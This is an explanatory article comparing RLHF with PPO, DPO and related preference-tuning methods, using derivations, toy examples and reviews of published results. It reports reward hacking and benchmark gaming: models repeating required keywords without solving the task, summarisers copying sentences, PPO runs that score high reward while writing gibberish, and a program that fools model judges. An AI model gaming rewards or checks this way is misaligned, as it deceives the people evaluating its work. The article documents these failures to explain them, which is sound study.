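# RLHF, DPO and later preference-tuning algorithms compared

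## What preference tuning is and what it tries to achieve

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that adjusts the model to give answers that people, or judges standing in for them, prefer. The training data are comparisons in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The first standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate scoring model to these comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning. Later algorithms change DPO's formula, or keep reinforcement learning but drop the parts that need the most computation. Researchers still disagree about which approach produces the best model and whether the more complex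 methods are worth the extra computation.

### Why predicting text is not enough

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It produces an answer by sampling a token from those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Pretraining fits the model to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This trains it to predict the likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a request is often something other than a reply.

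*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave his name and the dates of both his terms in two sentences.

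*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, traced the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at following instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

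Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and training raises the probability of every token in those answers. The model learns the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following. But good demonstrations are expensive, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A fixed set of demonstrations also does not adapt when the criteria change, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is rarely one correct answer for a writer to supply. Finally, SFT gives the model answers to imitate but none to avoid. A comparison provides both, and it applies to the whole answer, which Lambert offers as the intuition for why RLHF generalizes better to unfamiliar tasks.

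Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Lambert remarks in *Lecture 1* of his course that most people can tell which of two poems is better, but few can write a masterpiece. Comparisons are quick to collect, too. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. However, a comparison records only which answer won, without the margin or the reason.

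### Scores, comparisons and the shared objective

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π. For a prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces the answer y. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product is tiny for long answers, so algorithms work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −69. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower log-probabilities, regardless of quality.

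The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen answer, y_w, and a rejected answer, y_l.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" and only three answers are possible. Answer A is vague, B mentions the scattering of light but buries it in filler, and C explains the scattering clearly. Each answer has a true reward, a number that represents its quality. Nobody observes this number directly.

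| Answer | Reference probability | Log-probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.92 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2 |

The best answer is the one that the reference model seldom gives. Preference tuning has to find that out from comparisons, and for this it needs an assumption about how rewards turn into verdicts. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

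P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, and σ converts a difference in reward into a probability. C beats B with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73, and C beats A with probability σ(2 − 0) ≈ 0.88. So about 27% of comparisons between C and B favor B, even though C is better by construction.

That much noise is realistic, since InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and raters judged independently, a gap of about 1.6 would produce that agreement rate.

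The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to all three rewards changes no probability, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons cannot show how good an answer is in absolute terms. The model also places all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, it scores the short and detailed answers as nearly tied.

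With rewards defined, the goal looks simple: make high-reward answers more probable. In practice, though, the reward is an estimate from limited and noisy data, and a policy that chases it without restraint can end up exploiting the estimate's errors. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward over prompts from the dataset and answers from the policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Because the average is over the policy's own answers, the penalty is largest for a policy that often gives answers the reference model almost never gives. Lambert notes that PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm of the first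 RLHF systems) and DPO both optimise this objective, but in different ways.

The setting β fixes the price of departure. The toy case shows its effect on three candidate policies:

| Chances of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.1 | At β = 1 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 (reference) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 0.83 | −2.51 |
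| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 2.0 | 2.30 | 1.77 | −0.30 | −21.03 |

At a low β the reward dominates, so the policy that always answers C scores highest. At a high β the reference model itself is best, because almost any movement away from it adds more penalty than reward. In between, the best of the three policies is the one that shifts some probability to C and keeps the rest spread out. A low β is the right choice if the rewards are trustworthy, as this example assumes, but it is risky otherwise. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling β and every reward together leaves the best policy unchanged. DPO's derivation starts from an exact formula for the best policy at any given β.

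### Where the comparisons come from

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label the training data for InstructGPT, selecting them with a screening test and giving them written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result mostly reflects the preferences of those contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. A separate set of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did, which suggests that the training had not just fitted the original raters' tastes.

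Users can also provide comparisons. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. These are real users with their own questions, though they may reward polish over accuracy.

The third source is AI. It goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. In this method, a language model compares pairs of answers using a short list of written principles, and its judgments replace human labels on harmlessness. According to Lambert, much of the feedback in what is still called RLHF now comes from AI.

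Training runs also differ in where the answers come from. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, whose answers may come from an older version of the policy or from other models. In semi-online training, developers collect new pairs from the updated model at intervals. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes versions of DPO that do this at every iteration. Online training samples answers from the current policy at every step. Answers from the model being trained are called on-policy data.

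In the toy case, two independent draws from the reference model include C only 19% of the time, so an offline dataset would contain few comparisons that involve the best answer. Once the policy gives C with probability 0.4, two new draws from the policy include it 64% of the time. These new answers need labels, and human raters are too slow to provide them at every training step, so an automatic scorer must do it.

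### How researchers measure instruction following

The most direct test is a human win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a model's answer to a baseline's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Such studies are slow and expensive, and they are limited by what their raters can judge. Most comparisons of algorithms use a language model as judge instead.

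AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the score is the average probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's own score ranged from 22.9% when prompted to be brief to 64.3% when prompted to give detail. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

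Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length bias. The correction does not remove the judge's bias toward lists or toward answers in its own style. The benchmark's instructions are also fairly simple and all in English.

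Arena-Hard-Auto has harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to select 500 specific, demanding prompts from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, swapping their order the second time. Here too, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, and adjusting for length and formatting removed the advantage. The selection leans towards technical questions and excludes languages other than English and multi-turn conversations. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, OpenAI's models also ranked slightly higher than they did with human voters.

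Both benchmarks can be gamed. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a program that returns the same irrelevant text whatever the prompt. It scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, while the best verified model at the time scored 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. The text was deliberately designed to fool the judge, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it, but the result shows that a model can get a high win rate from a model judge without answering the question.

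IFEval checks answers with short programs instead of judges. Its 541 prompts, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), contain 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The strict score uses the answer as written, while the loose score ignores stray formatting or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is", which means it can pass some answers that break the rule.

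With so few instruction types, developers can train models for the test. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench from 58 new types and found that leading models at the time scored below 50% on it, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval. They attributed the gap to overfitting, but they had also chosen the new instructions to be hard, which must account for some of it. Both tests are still in use, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports scores on each.

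The graver weakness is that the checks ignore the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning on checkable instructions, and the two kinds of benchmark moved in opposite directions:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 |
| After DPO, then training on checkable instructions | 92.2 | 21.3 |

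In one case of this over-optimisation, the prompt posed a pricing problem about a flower shop and required certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords and did not attempt the problem. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same over-optimisation in Qwen2.5-7B. As training on such checks went on, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, while the IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 76.4%.

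Their own benchmark adds requirements on content. None of 17 models, including several of the strongest from 2026, scored above 0.85 when the instructions applied to the whole answer. But these scores depend on a language model's judgment, because no program can check content. That judge matched human annotators only moderately well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.73.

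## The case for a reward model and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by sampling many answers and making the ones with high rewards more likely. One training run can use a million answers or more, far more than people can grade, so RLHF grades them with a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons.

### From simulated robots to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula while training the policy on the model's scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm older than PPO. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions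 with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define as a formula.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained with PPO and added the penalty for straying from the reference model. In one task, raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

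Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 labels the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred these copies to human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. The training had worked as designed, but the preference was badly specified. The raters' instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check.

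Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more effort into guiding their raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback, until raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They also collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, because Ziegler and colleagues had found continuous collection hard to debug and check for quality. The dataset has 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

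People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered the preference rate by only about five percentage points. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way on only Reddit posts also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

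This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations for the supervised models. They also had no direct method to compare against, because DPO was not published until three years later.

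### Training the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Researchers replace its final layer, which outputs the next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. The model processes the prompt and the answer, and its output at the last token is the score r(x, y). Training minimises this loss over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

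The loss is small when the chosen answer's score is well above the rejected one's. Suppose the reward model initially scores two answers about the blue sky, B at 0.5 and C at 0.2, and a rater prefers C. The predicted probability of that preference is σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. An update raises C's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the error of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. Once C leads by 3, the predicted probability is 0.95, and another preference for C barely changes the scores.

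Verdicts for B have the opposite effect. If 73% of raters prefer C, the average loss is lowest when C's score is about 1 higher than B's, which is the true gap in the toy case. The margin can therefore be inferred from how often raters prefer C, even though a single comparison does not record it. In practice, most pairs are judged by only one rater, so the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

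For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the resulting pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. Since only differences between scores matter, they then shifted the trained model's scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero.

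Stiennon and colleagues tested what their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had learned. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

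### How PPO trains the policy

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF uses four models. In the largest InstructGPT run they were:

| Model | Parameters | Role | Does it change during this stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | 175 billion | Supplies the probabilities from which the KL penalty is computed | No |
| Reward model | 6 billion | Scores each finished answer | No |
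| Critic | 6 billion | Predicts the reward still to come, before each token | Yes |

Each round starts with the policy answering a batch of prompts. No human labels these answers. The reward model scores each one, and the training program subtracts the penalty for departing from the reference model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is β times the KL divergence, so maximising R maximises the shared objective of RLHF and DPO. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

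An answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, which means the penalty splits into one small amount per token. The reward model's score arrives only at the end. Here is an invented example, with β = 0.1 and a reward-model score of 2 for the answer "Scattered blue light":

| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Reward at this token | Reward from here to the end | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
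|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| blue | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| light | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| end marker | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

The policy receives a penalty for "Scattered" because it is three times as likely as the reference model to use the word there. The advantage in the last column is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. A positive advantage means the answer turned out better than predicted from that point, so training should make the token more probable.

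The critic matters because a raw score is hard to interpret. If most answers to an easy prompt score about 3, an answer that scores 2.5 is poor, even though its score is positive. Training on raw scores would raise that answer's probability, and the policy would need many more samples to favor the better answers. The critic learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Both OpenAI teams initialized it with the reward model's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues kept it separate from the policy because early updates to a shared network could damage the policy's pretrained abilities.

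Most implementations calculate the advantage with a slightly different formula, generalised advantage estimation. It adds up the step-by-step surprises in the critic's predictions and gives less weight to later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = R_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

Here R_t is the reward at token t, V_t is the critic's prediction before that token, and later rewards are not discounted. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the subtraction in the table. A lower λ, typically 0.95, reduces the noise but depends more on the critic's accuracy.

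Finally, the policy needs updating, and this is where PPO differs from earlier algorithms. Sampling is slow, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. But after the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated updates can push the new one much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how much the policy can gain from any one token. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

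min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The usual ε is 0.2.

The policy sampled "Scattered" with probability 0.30, and the token's advantage was 0.82. Suppose a few updates have raised the probability to 0.42. The ratio ρ is now 1.4, so the unclipped term is 1.4 × 0.82 = 1.15 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.82 = 0.98. PPO uses the smaller term, which stays at 0.98 however much further the probability rises, so this token no longer contributes to raising it. Its contribution stopped at a probability of 0.36, where ρ reached 1.2, so updates for other tokens must have raised the probability from there to 0.42.

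Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. If a token has an advantage of −0.5 and its probability has risen by 40% anyway, the unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped one is −0.6. PPO again uses the smaller term, here the unclipped one, so training still pushes the probability back down.

The limit applies to each batch separately. In the next round the policy samples new answers and ρ resets to 1, so the probability of "Scattered" could keep climbing. The KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

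Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty on the size of each update averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, though the average was negative only because of a very low score on one task. The test explains why PPO became a standard algorithm, but the policies were tiny networks that controlled robot joints, so it does not establish how much clipping matters for a large language model.

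### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's models. Each of the three stages had its own dataset:

| Stage | What raters supplied | Training prompts from raters | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
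| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

In the PPO stage, the policy generated about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, with β set to 0.02. The reward model had 6 billion parameters regardless of the policy's size, because a reward model with 175 billion was less stable in training and required much more compute to use.

InstructGPT's comparison with SFT is better evidence for the value of the reward model and PPO than its more famous result, in which a small InstructGPT beat the far larger GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should draw only on the text provided. As in the summarisation work, though, the SFT model was trained on less human data, so the 73% reflects the effects of both the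 rankings and reinforcement learning.

The training also did some damage. On several standard benchmarks the PPO model scored below the GPT-3 model it came from, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
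| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows results for the remedy used in the released InstructGPT models. With each PPO update, the researchers added an update that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, using eight times as many pretraining examples as sampled answers. The added updates recovered most of the loss on reading comprehension and translation but very little on DROP, where the SFT model had already lost most of the points. Recovery was better when the prompt included worked examples. It was then complete on SQuADv2 and nearly complete on DROP. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as before.

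As an alternative, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the normal value, the drops in benchmark performance remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty covers only the policy's answers to customers' prompts, which include few tasks like those in the benchmarks.

### One set of comparisons, many answers

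The strongest argument for reinforcement learning with a reward model is that the reward model can score answers nobody has labelled, so the policy can train on its own output for as long as the scores remain reliable. Ziegler and colleagues drew two million samples in each training run. In their experiments with 5,000 human choices, that was 400 samples per choice.

The toy case shows what training on the model's current output adds. Answer B has a reward of 1, and the reference model's average reward is 0.6. Ignoring the KL penalty, B's advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training at first makes B more probable. Once the probabilities have shifted to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 1.2 and B's advantage is −0.2. B is now worse than average, so training moves probability from B to C. The baseline moved without any new comparisons from raters, which can't happen with a fixed list of preference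 pairs because it has no such baseline.

The method can also produce better answers than any that people wrote for it. Imitation trains a model to match its demonstrations, including their flaws. Stiennon and colleagues' models, however, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human ones in the dataset.

This case depends on the reward model accurately judging answers it was not trained on, and early evidence was encouraging. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of raters and tested them on a fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% for the training groups to 69.6% for the fifth. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained on Reddit summaries, agreed with raters on news summaries 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

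The policy changes during training, and its answers drift away from those that raters compared. If optimization goes far enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Advocates propose collecting new comparisons on the updated policy's answers and refitting the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. A reward model therefore reduces the need for human labelling, but labelling has to continue if training does. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons still came from SFT models, with only some from PPO models.

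### Why PPO was hard to reproduce

The main complaint about RLHF was that outsiders struggled to reproduce its results. Few people complained that the results were bad. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation work, which they chose partly because short summaries are easy to evaluate. They documented 25 details of the data, the reward model and PPO. Many look trivial, but a mistake in one can spoil a training run without producing an error message.

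Programmers often use the marker that ends an answer as filler too, to make all the texts in a batch the same length. Training ignores filler, so a model trained that way does not learn to stop writing. The reward model's output is meaningful only at this marker, so an answer cut off before it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such answers a fixed score of −1, as they suspect OpenAI did.

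Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a different problem. It makes the same token's probability vary from one calculation to the next, so PPO's ratio ρ can differ from 1 before the first update, when it should be exactly 1. The KL penalty also becomes unreliable.

With these details in place, the reproduction succeeded. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three stages, without the searches OpenAI had run, and their results improved with model size. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. A defender of PPO could fairly say that it had been hard to reproduce mostly because these details were poorly documented.

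A higher value of the RLHF objective does not guarantee better summaries. Huang and colleagues trained each model size four times with different random seeds, and two of the runs at the smallest size, 1 billion parameters, failed. Their policies wrote strings of words without spaces, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs had reached higher values of the RLHF objective than the others, so anyone watching only the training reward would have picked them as the best.

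Other researchers had similar trouble. The ICLR blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduces OpenAI's 2019 code and covers details that "often go unnoticed". *Delve into PPO* lists reward design and the training process among the obstacles. PPO also needs three or four models in memory and must generate new answers throughout training.

These objections apply to PPO's engineering and don't weaken the argument for scoring fresh answers. Researchers looking for alternatives therefore split. Some took DPO's route, while others kept reinforcement learning and dropped only the critic, in algorithms called RLOO and GRPO. PPO itself remains a starting point for new algorithms. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from PPO's clipped objective and aims to remove the clipping.

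## The case for training directly on preference pairs

PPO looks for the best policy by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting their probabilities, but the objective it maximises also has an exact solution. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used that solution to replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss on preference pairs. They presented DPO as a simpler, more stable and less computationally demanding way to pursue the same goal as RLHF, since the policy generates no answers during training.

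### From the shared objective to a loss

The derivation takes four steps, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through line by line.

First, solve the objective. For one prompt, RLHF maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's answers. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β = log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ] )

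The right-hand side resembles a KL divergence between the policy and a version of the reference model reweighted by reward. The reweighted values do not add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

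Researchers knew this formula long before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite work going back to a 2007 paper on robot control. The formula on its own is of little use for language models, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

The second step is to rearrange the formula so that it gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

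r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Third, substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the impossible sum disappears:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Finally, put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and adjust it to make the raters' verdicts as probable as possible:

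loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with β log( π / π_ref ) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. DPO trains a reward model that shares all its parameters with the policy, though Wolfe notes in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* that some practitioners think it avoids reward modelling altogether.

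### The three answers again

The formula for π* gives the exact best policy for the question about the blue sky. At β = 1, answer A's weight is 0.5 × e^0 = 0.5, B's is 0.4 × e^1 = 1.09 and C's is 0.1 × e^2 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.33, gives the probabilities below.

| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Best policy at β = 1 | Implicit reward | Best policy at β = 0.5 | Implicit reward |
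|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.215 | −0.84 | 0.056 | −1.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.16 | 0.332 | −0.09 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.318 | 1.16 | 0.612 | 0.91 |

At β = 1 this policy achieves an objective of 0.84, slightly better than the 0.83 of the best candidate policy in the earlier table. B is still more likely than C, even though C is better, because B is four times as likely as C under the reference model. At β = 0.5 the reward has more influence, and C becomes more likely than B.

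At each value of β, the implicit rewards are lower than the true rewards by a constant, β log Z(x), which is 0.84 in one case and 1.09 in the other. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gaps, so C still leads B by 1 and B still leads A by 1. The two models' probabilities and β are therefore enough to calculate how much better C is than B. DPO training works in the opposite direction, starting from the verdicts, in which C beats B about 73% of the time, and changing the policy until the implicit rewards predict them.

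Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. If we group together all reward functions that differ only in this way, each group contains exactly one that equals β log( π / π_ref ) for some policy π.

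### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and RLHF have the same solution only if raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings of several answers, which relies on a similar assumption. The reference model must also give every answer a probability above zero, since otherwise the log-ratio is undefined.

The derivation also maximises over all possible probability distributions, whereas a real policy is a network with a fixed number of parameters. For the derivation's result to hold in practice, the network has to be able to represent π*, the reward model in RLHF has to be able to represent the true reward, and both training procedures have to reach their optimum.

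Finally, the data must be sufficient to determine the reward gaps between all the answers the policy might give. Suppose raters only compared A with B. At β = 1, the DPO loss would be lowest when B was about 2.2 times as likely as A, but it would be the same whether C had a probability of 0.01 or 0.9, because the comparisons would contain no information about C.

Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the proof does not guarantee that the two methods will produce the same model.

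### What each update does

The loss takes three lines of code:

```
policy_gap = policy_logp_chosen - policy_logp_rejected
reference_gap = reference_logp_chosen - reference_logp_rejected
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap))
```

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, and after some training the policy gives them −38 and −36. The chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's is −2 under the policy and −5 under the reference model, a difference of 3. With β = 0.1, the chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.3 higher than the rejected one's, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. The policy is still more likely to produce the rejected answer, but the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly because it measures change from the reference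 model.

The gradient of the loss, which determines the direction of each update, is

−β · w · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ), where w = σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w )

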